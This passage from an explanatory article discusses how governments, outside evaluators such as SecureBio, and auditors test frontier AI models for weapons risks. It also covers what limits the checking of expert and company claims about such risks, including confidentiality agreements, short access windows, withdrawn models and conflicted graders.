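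The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Its public work on weapons risks includes a partnership with the company Scale, which released a chemistry benchmark in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

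The US government also has a voluntary testing scheme, which the Trump administration finalised in August 2026. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the tests measure hacking ability and that a White House official did not immediately explain how the results would be reported. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the administration had still not published the framework in September, so outsiders can learn little from it about biology.

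Companies also bring in outside evaluators, who often see more than governments publish. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters or training to refuse. It discloses whether the developer paid for the work and doesn't accept payment that depends on the results. Developers can read its public reports before publication and ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't make it remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds hazardous information, it discloses whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

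SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* follows these rules. It identifies the versions tested and explains that OpenAI had switched off the model's biological content filters. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose the methods. Readers learned considerably less about the tests behind the newspaper's transcripts. However, SecureBio still depended on OpenAI for access to the model.

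Auditors may soon join them. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to hire external auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". An auditor could examine how a company decided that a conversation was harmless, including the records that outsiders never see. It is too early to know whether any auditor will do that or publish the findings.

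### What stands in the way

An expert may have signed an agreement that forbids even naming the chatbot, as Relman did. Companies could write contracts that protect their legitimate business secrets but let testers disclose the model, the date, the method and an overall verdict. SecureBio's rules suggest that some developers will accept such terms.

Companies also decide who gets a version without safeguards, and for how long. SecureBio had pre-release access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Eight days is enough to run existing benchmarks, but probably not to recruit 20 graduates, collect their dossiers and have six specialists grade them. An outside comparison of that kind would usually have to happen after release, and the company would have to keep providing access.

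By then, the company may have withdrawn the version that produced the transcript, in which case outsiders can't ask it the same question again. Companies could keep withdrawn models and run them for an approved reviewer.

Disinterested graders are hard to find in such a small field, and excluding everyone with a stake would leave graders who know less. A mixed panel whose members disclose their interests is more realistic, and blind grading makes it harder for them to favour a side. Publishing each grader's average score, without names if necessary, would show whether the result depended on one side's graders.

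Even well-run checks may be hard to compare. The Frontier Model Forum points out that outside assessors design their studies differently because they have no technical standards to follow. NTI's working group is developing a common reporting template, which could help. But its members are allowed to discuss only public information, so they can't examine a withheld transcript.

### When the details are missing

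Most claims will lack some of these details for now, which limits what a reader can conclude. Without a comparison with search, for example, a panel hasn't shown uplift even if every expert on it is alarmed. Missing details don't make a claim false, especially if a contract or a real hazard kept them out.

A credible expert's warning can still justify a closer look before anyone has filled those gaps. A company or government can ask to see the full transcript. Grading a set of answers takes a few weeks of specialists' time, and a company can restrict a feature in the meantime if the danger seems serious enough.

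Company denials deserve the same scrutiny. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" at a Stanford workshop. If a company says its experts found a conversation harmless, readers need to know who the experts were, what kind of user they had in mind and what they compared the answer with. Without these details, the company's verdict is as hard to check as a scientist's statement that a secret protocol would work.
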